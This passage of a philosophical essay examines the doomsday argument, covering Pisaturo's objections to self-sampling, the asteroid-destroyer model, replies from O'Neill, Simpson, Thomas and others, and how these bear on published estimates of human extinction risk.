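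The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that someone without data should make no prediction and should go and get some. Monton and Kierland imagine that he might defend this for geysers by saying that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers in the park are equally old and about to stop, so it would not be unusual for the old one to stop. They find Sober's position consistent but hard to maintain in practice, and they note that one may make a prediction while waiting for better data.

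They get their numbers from Gott's 1994 prior, which is proportional to 1/T. Their best argument for it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that no other prior makes the predictions independent of both the visitor's arrival date and the unit of time. The prior gives a single probability rather than the range that Coolen's method gives, but it applies only if the visitor has no idea how long geysers usually last.

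We do have such an idea about marriages. If you came across a couple married for one minute, Gott's rule would give them an even chance of separating within the next minute. Monton and Kierland reject that figure but still think it reasonable to expect a couple married for years to stay together longer than one married for weeks.

Their shift also depends on how you came across the thing. Suppose all geysers last either an hour or many years, and a tour bus takes you to see one start. After ten minutes you have learned nothing about which kind it is, because you would have seen those ten minutes in either case. If the bus had instead happened to pass a geyser that was ten minutes old, its age would have been evidence for the shorter duration. In Coolen's method, ten minutes of survival are evidence that a geyser will last longer, even if you watched from the start, because the method allows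 for failure in any minute.

### Years or births

Coolen's lower probability is the same whether one measures time in years or days, but like Gott's rule it changes if one counts births instead. In Bostrom's example, the lower probability that humanity will last another 1,200 years is 25 percent counting births and 99.4 percent counting years.

The 2009 paper offers an objective standard for choosing between time, population and other measures. Pisaturo stated a standard plainly in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*: count the unit over which the risk is constant. If every year is equally dangerous, count years, and if every birth adds the same risk, count births. Both can't be right when the birth rate is growing exponentially, because a constant risk per year then means a shrinking risk per birth. Pisaturo says that Gott made a similar point in 1994, as did Willard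 Wells in his 2009 book *Apocalypse When?*

This standard is better than choosing a reference class by taste, and it fits Coolen's requirement that the trials be alike. Asteroids don't strike more often when more people are alive, so years are the natural unit for that risk. The risk that somebody will engineer a deadly virus may depend more on how many people there are. But applying the standard requires some knowledge of the causes of extinction, and rules of this kind appeal most to people who lack that knowledge. The standard also gives no single answer for humanity if we face several risks that vary in different ways.

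### The asteroid argument

Pisaturo also uses the constant-risk standard to attack self-sampling. He imagines a species whose only serious danger is an asteroid strike, which has the same probability q every year. The present lies somewhere in a window of N years without a strike. For it to be year Y of that window, there must have been a strike at the beginning, then Y safe years up to now, then N − Y more safe years, and finally another strike. The probability of all this is:

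q × (1−q)^Y × (1−q)^(N−Y) × q = q²(1−q)^N

Y no longer appears, so the present is equally likely to be any of the N years. Self-sampling gives the same result if one counts years.

Now suppose the species has just built an asteroid destroyer, which reduces the yearly risk from q to a much smaller r. The probability becomes:

q × (1−q)^Y × (1−r)^(N−Y) × r

The present is more likely to fall early in the window, where the past duration Y is small, because the past was dangerous enough to make long survival unlikely, while a long future is likely. Suppose the yearly risk of ending is 1/1,000 in the past (q) and 1/100,000 in the future (r), and the window is 10,000 years long. The chance that the present falls in the first 1,000 years is then about 63 percent, compared with 10 percent under self-sampling.

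The doomsday shift then disappears. Suppose the species learns that it is in year 500 of a window that will last either 10,000 years or a million. Year 500 is a hundred times more probable in the shorter window under self-sampling, but almost equally probable in both under Pisaturo's formula, so being in year 500 is no evidence for the shorter one.

Even if the risk is the same every year, learning which year it is need not be a reason to expect the end sooner. The cancellation that Caves and Olum described applies here too, so next year's risk stays at q.

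Pisaturo argues that Leslie's own assumptions resemble the case with the asteroid destroyer. Leslie supposes that the risk per birth will fall dramatically if humanity survives the next century and a half, because people will then spread through the galaxy. The doomsday argument requires such a fall to limit the choice to doom soon or doom very much later. But Pisaturo says that if the risk per birth will fall, one can't also treat oneself as a random draw from all human births.

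A LessWrong commenter called Manfred objected that Y in the formula is both the present year and the year in which the species completes its defence, so moving the present also moves the defence. In Manfred's view, the equation shows only that a species is more likely to last N years if it builds its defences early. Manfred wanted to vary the present while keeping the date of the defence fixed. If the defence always arrives in year 500 of a 10,000-year window, 95 percent of the years come after it, and a random inhabitant will probably live in one of them.

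Pisaturo replied that he treats the present as fixed and the date of the last asteroid strike as variable. To match Leslie's case more closely, he moved the completion of the destroyer to 150 years from now. The present would still very probably be near the start of a very long window. He conceded that self-sampling is much less wrong for a short window, but the doomsday argument compares short windows with long ones, so a large error about the long window makes the comparison unreliable.

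His reply holds against Leslie's set-up, because Leslie places the colonization of the galaxy 150 years from *now*, however many people have already been born. People who know that they live shortly before a great fall in risk already know something important about their place in history. According to the e-book, a statement that the risk was high in the past and will be low in the future is true only of the present, and one can't remove this information without affecting the prior probabilities that depend on it.

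Manfred's objection shows that the calculation does not refute self-sampling. A doomsayer can start with a random inhabitant who doesn't know when the defence will arrive, and then treat learning that it has just arrived as evidence. A random inhabitant has one chance in 10,000 of living in the year it arrives if the window is 10,000 years long, and one in a million if it is a million years long. This restores the full shift towards the shorter history. Manfred was also right that Pisaturo had not shown that we should expect a long future, because Pisaturo's formula takes the length of the window as given.

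To argue this way, the doomsayer needs a prior that leaves out both our birth rank and our position relative to the fall in risk. Schwarz's device provides such a prior, unlike Leslie's list of threats. Pisaturo's method takes the present as its starting point, which keeps the chance of disaster in that case at 1/2, but a believer in self-sampling would reject that starting point.

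## Replies, related criticisms and extinction estimates, 2010 to 2026

Few later writers have discussed Pisaturo's paper. In 2024 Cambridge University Press's page for *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* listed five works citing it, and Gott, Leslie and Bostrom do not appear to have replied in print. Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* (2016) lists eight recent contributions to the debate, but not Pisaturo's. The works discussed below therefore answer the same objections, but mostly do not respond to Pisaturo himself.

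### O'Neill and the one-way shift

Ben O'Neill came closest to Pisaturo's position. In *Assessing the "Bayesian Shift" in the Doomsday Argument* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2014), he also accuses doomsayers of confusing future with total duration, and he adds an objection from probability theory. The doomsday argument seems to give everybody, whatever their birth rank, reason to expect an earlier end than they did before. O'Neill says that evidence cannot work like this. If you know you will be more confident of something tomorrow whatever you see, you should already be more confident today, because your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might end up with, weighted by your chance of ending up with each.

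The doomsday argument passes this test if the two totals are fixed in advance. Suppose you give even odds to 80 billion and 80 trillion births and reason as a random human who has not yet learned their rank. Your chance of being among the first 80 billion is 50.05 percent, and learning that you were would raise the probability of the short total to 99.9 percent. Your chance of having a higher rank is 49.95 percent, and learning that you did would rule out the short total. The weighted average is 50 percent, the probability you started with. The blog post *suspicious arguments regarding cow counting* notes that Bostrom had answered a similar complaint in the same way, by pointing out that your rank might have eliminated the shorter future.

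O'Neill is right about people who place both possible dooms after their own birth rank. If everyone in history started with even odds on 20 billion or 80 trillion births still to come, and then applied the doomsday factor, the billionth human would favour the early end by about 3,800 to 1, the 60 billionth by 1,000 to 1 and the 900 billionth by 88 to 1. No rank favours the long future, so even odds cannot have been the right starting point for someone who didn't know their rank. Pisaturo makes the same objection to the prior by a different argument.

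### Are we typical?

In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) suggests checking that self-sampling is reasonable by comparing your blood type, hair colour and country of birth with those of the world's population. You will mostly find yourself in the larger groups. If amnesia made you forget your country, you would think a populous one more likely. Simpson thinks planets colonized by humans would be like additional countries, and he sees no reason to treat them differently if their inhabitants had evolved there. He asks why your position in time should be any less typical than your position in space.

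Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, answers that we know how people are distributed over the Earth but not over time, since we have records of the past and none of the future. In a partial reply, Simpson imagines that everybody is ranked by latitude of birth, starting at the South Pole, and that you know nothing about what lies north of your own birthplace. The number of people born to your south would still be a reasonable guide to the number born to your north.

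But the northerners in the latitude example already exist, so the example doesn't address the case where nothing has yet settled how many people will be born. Leslie conceded that the doomsday argument may be weaker in that case.

Simpson also uses latitude to defend the choice of reference class. He can count himself among Scots, Europeans or people born in a particular hospital, and his rank in each group gives a fair estimate of its size. The estimate goes wrong only if he picks a landmark because it is close to him. For the same reason, he says, nobody should forecast an imminent apocalypse from the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons.

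Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give the newest defence of self-sampling in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They take as evidence everything an observer knows about herself, including her birth rank, and consider the joint probability that such a person exists and that a random draw from all observers picks her. If humanity reaches her rank, the probability that someone with her exact characteristics exists there doesn't depend on how many people come later. The probability that the draw picks her is 1/N, where N is the total number of humans. The product is therefore inversely proportional to N, so the evidence still favours a total of 80 billion over 80 trillion by a factor of 1,000.

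No literal draw has to take place. They imagine a professor writing a program that lets any observer reach conclusions from their own memories. If there are N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them is using it.

Critics object that some people who reason this way will reach absurd conclusions. The last survivor of a catastrophe, for instance, would have reason to think that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept this but point out that every statistical method misleads people with unusual data. They add that a real survivor would know a lot about the past population, which would easily outweigh the 1/N factor.

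That last remark applies to us too, because we also know much besides our birth rank. Schwarz illustrates this with a colony of bacteria that has doubled every hour for days and now numbers 100 million. You would not spread your belief evenly over all possible totals, because you would expect the growth to continue for a while. Humanity's growth likewise favours larger totals, although we also have reason to think this growth will end soon. Schwarz finds it really hard to say how all this evidence adds up.

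### Self-indication and known chances

Matthew Adelstein thinks that anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption must accept the doomsday argument and even worse conclusions (*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, 2024). He imagines a nuclear device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, produces 47, which has a 2 percent chance of happening. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people in total, self-sampling raises the probability of destruction to about 95 percent.

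He also borrows a case from Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*. Adam and Eve, the only two humans, resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Doomsday reasoning implies that Adam can confidently expect the deer. Bostrom accepted this, saying that probabilistic reasoning misleads some people in unusual circumstances and that Adam's resolution would not *cause* a deer to appear. Adelstein replies that the problem is that Adam would be unreasonable to expect the deer, not that he will probably be wrong.

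Self-indication avoids all this by cancelling the effect of an early birth rank. It faces Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher objection, which Adelstein does not find convincing.

Simpson claims that the doomsday argument survives even if one accepts self-indication. He treats each civilization as an urn, with its balls numbered from 1 in order of birth, and pours all the balls into one urn. A million balls would include 50,000 numbered 20 if they came from urns of 20, but only 1,000 if they came from urns of 1,000. Drawing a 20 therefore favours the smaller urns by 50 to 1. A preference for more observers makes no difference, because the extra observers could just as well belong to extra civilizations as to larger ones.

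This works only because Simpson fixes the total number of observers before dividing them into civilizations, so larger civilizations must be fewer. The alternative is to assume that there are 1,000 civilizations whatever their size, because the number of planets where intelligence arises has nothing to do with how long it lasts. There would then be 1,000 balls numbered 20 whether each urn held 20 balls or 1,000, and self-indication would cancel the shift as before. I find the second assumption more natural, and Simpson gives no reason to prefer his own.

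Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches Adelstein's answers more directly in *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021). Thomas starts from David Lewis's principle that one should usually match one's beliefs to the known chances. If the generator has a 2 percent chance of producing 47, then someone who knows who and when they are should be 2 percent confident that it produces 47. Thomas doesn't think we should have to settle the stranger question of what they should have believed when they had no idea who they were before we reason about chance in the ordinary way.

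Adelstein could say that this amounts to self-indication, since anyone who assigns a probability of 2 percent after learning an early rank must have started with a higher one. That seems right for known chances, but a rule about them does not by itself imply that physicists should favour the more populous of two theories of the universe, so Thomas has less to explain away.

Carter may never have meant the strong version of the doomsday argument. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, his argument can change your estimate only within the range of chances of doom that you already consider possible. If you think the true chance is either 5 or 50 percent, your birth rank may raise your estimate towards 50 percent but never above it. If you know that the chance is 2 percent, your birth rank cannot change your estimate.

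Northcott imagines an asteroid with a known 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth in a few days and killing everyone. He thinks someone who accepts the doomsday argument must lower this figure, because birth rank alone makes an end within days very improbable. They would not have to lower the figure for a second asteroid with the same chance of hitting Mars, though the physics is the same.

Northcott argues that the astronomers' calculation simply "trumps" the doomsayer's figure of 0.1 percent, so the answer is 50 percent. He rejects averaging the two figures with weights based on their precision, which would give about 25 percent if they were equally precise and 49.995 percent if the doomsayer's margin of error were a hundred times wider.

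Northcott's doomsayer sounds more like Gott than Leslie. Gott's rule makes it very unlikely that humanity will end within days, so it would lower the astronomers' even odds of a collision. Leslie's argument starts from those odds and raises them, because a collision would keep the total number of humans small. Northcott does leave some room for the doomsayer's argument where the ordinary estimate is very uncertain, as estimates of human extinction are.

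### Does survival show that we are safe?

Pisaturo holds that long survival is evidence of safety. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom cast doubt on this sort of inference. They argued that the historical record makes catastrophes that kill everyone look rarer than they are, because nobody can find one in their own past. They called the histories we could not have observed the "anthropic shadow". Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this shadow does not bias estimates of risk based on the historical record.

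Suppose that a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting before each generation, and that life survives only one eruption in ten. Surviving generations will typically find a record of one eruption for every eleven generations, because histories with more eruptions have mostly ended. The true chance is then 5.5 times the recorded frequency. Thomas accepts this arithmetic but says it omits the evidence that survival itself provides. A planet with so many deadly eruptions would almost certainly have lost its inhabitants long ago, so survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel, and a long record of one eruption in eleven generations supports a true chance of about one in eleven.

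He illustrates this with Jill, an observer on Mars who could have watched life on Earth die out. When it doesn't, she naturally concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that each knows their own identity, which isn't evidence about volcanoes.

The same reasoning defends an estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published in 2019. If humanity faces a constant natural risk μ of extinction each year, its chance of surviving 200,000 years is e to the power −200,000μ. For a risk of 7 in 100,000 a year, that chance is about one in a million. For a risk of one in 100 million, it is nearly 1, so our survival favours the lower risk by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues worried that this evidence might be illusory, since a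 species may take a very long time to produce anyone able to study its history. Thomas replies that if we needed a long safe period to get here, we must have had one, and that this is good evidence of low risk.

A committed believer in self-sampling can still reject Thomas's argument, because he assumes that Jill may reason about chances in the ordinary way without first asking how the number of observers depends on them. He expects this assumption to be controversial. If the argument holds, Pisaturo's use of past survival is sound for risks that have stayed the same, and it requires neither self-sampling nor self-indication.

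### The estimates

Simpson's model yields an extinction risk of about 0.2 percent a year, a 13 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and an even chance that humanity lasts about 700 more years. With his choice of priors, the model reduces to Gott's rule applied to births, in which the probability density for the total number of births N, given r births so far, is r/N². Simpson assumes 100 billion past births, give or take a factor of three, and 140 million more each year. Dividing the annual births by the past births gives a risk of 0.14 percent a year, which the uncertainty about past births raises slightly.

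A LessWrong essay, *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, does the same calculation starting from about 2025, with 118 billion past births and 132 million births a year. It puts the chance of extinction at 8 percent by 2100, 50 percent by 2919 and 95 percent by the year 19010. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses nearly identical inputs and gives a 50 percent chance that the last birth will come between 295 and 2,659 years from now.

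These dates depend heavily on the assumed birth rate. In the essay's example, someone in 1965 thinks that 60 billion people have been born and that annual births, then 120 million, will grow by 2 percent a year. That person should expect an even chance of doom by 2085. With constant births, the date is 2465. Counting years instead of births makes an even bigger difference. Based on 200,000 years of survival, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.04 percent, roughly 1/200 of the essay's estimate.

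Under the doomsday argument, falling birth rates delay extinction because the remaining births take longer to occur. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) instead treats falling birth rates as the cause of extinction. It extends the recent decline in the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, and concludes that the last humans will die by 2394. The paper calls a lasting recovery in fertility implausible, which is a strong assumption to make about the next 369 years.

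The fossil record points to much lower risks. Even 7 in 100,000 a year, a rate our survival makes hard to believe, would mean only about a 0.5 percent chance of extinction by 2100. But Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues deliberately excluded human-made dangers, which account for most of the risk in estimates that start from a list of hazards. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Ord's figure of one in six by 2100, of which about 10 percentage points come from artificial intelligence. In March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent. For AI alone, experts' guesses run from 0 to almost 100 percent. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

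Experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent. The LessWrong essay describes the closeness of this figure to its own 8 percent as almost reassuring. The agreement should offer little reassurance because, as the essay acknowledges, the experts knew about the doomsday argument and it had some influence on them.

### What Pisaturo's objections would change

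Pisaturo's objections would rule out any figure obtained by raising a hazard-based estimate of extinction risk to account for our birth rank. One example is the 99.5 percent that results from multiplying the odds in Ord's one-in-six estimate by a thousand. The objections would also rule out Leslie's increase from 5 to 40 percent.

The birth-count forecasts can be kept in a weaker form. Simpson uses total numbers throughout, so he does not confuse future with total duration, but he relies on self-sampling, which Pisaturo rejects. Coolen's formula still gives the same numbers, but only as limits. On the LessWrong essay's inputs, humanity has *at least* an even chance of reaching 2919 and *at most* an 8 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The date of 19010 no longer follows, and neither does Gott's upper limit. Even these limits assume that every birth carries the same risk. If every year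 carries the same risk instead, the limit for 2100 is 0.04 percent.

Pisaturo's objections do not affect the fossil estimate, the fertility projection or the lists of hazards, because none of these depends on treating us as a random draw from all humans. The 0.04 percent limit does not refute Ord's figure, because it applies only if the coming decades resemble the last 200,000 years. Ord's figure is so high largely because he thinks they won't.
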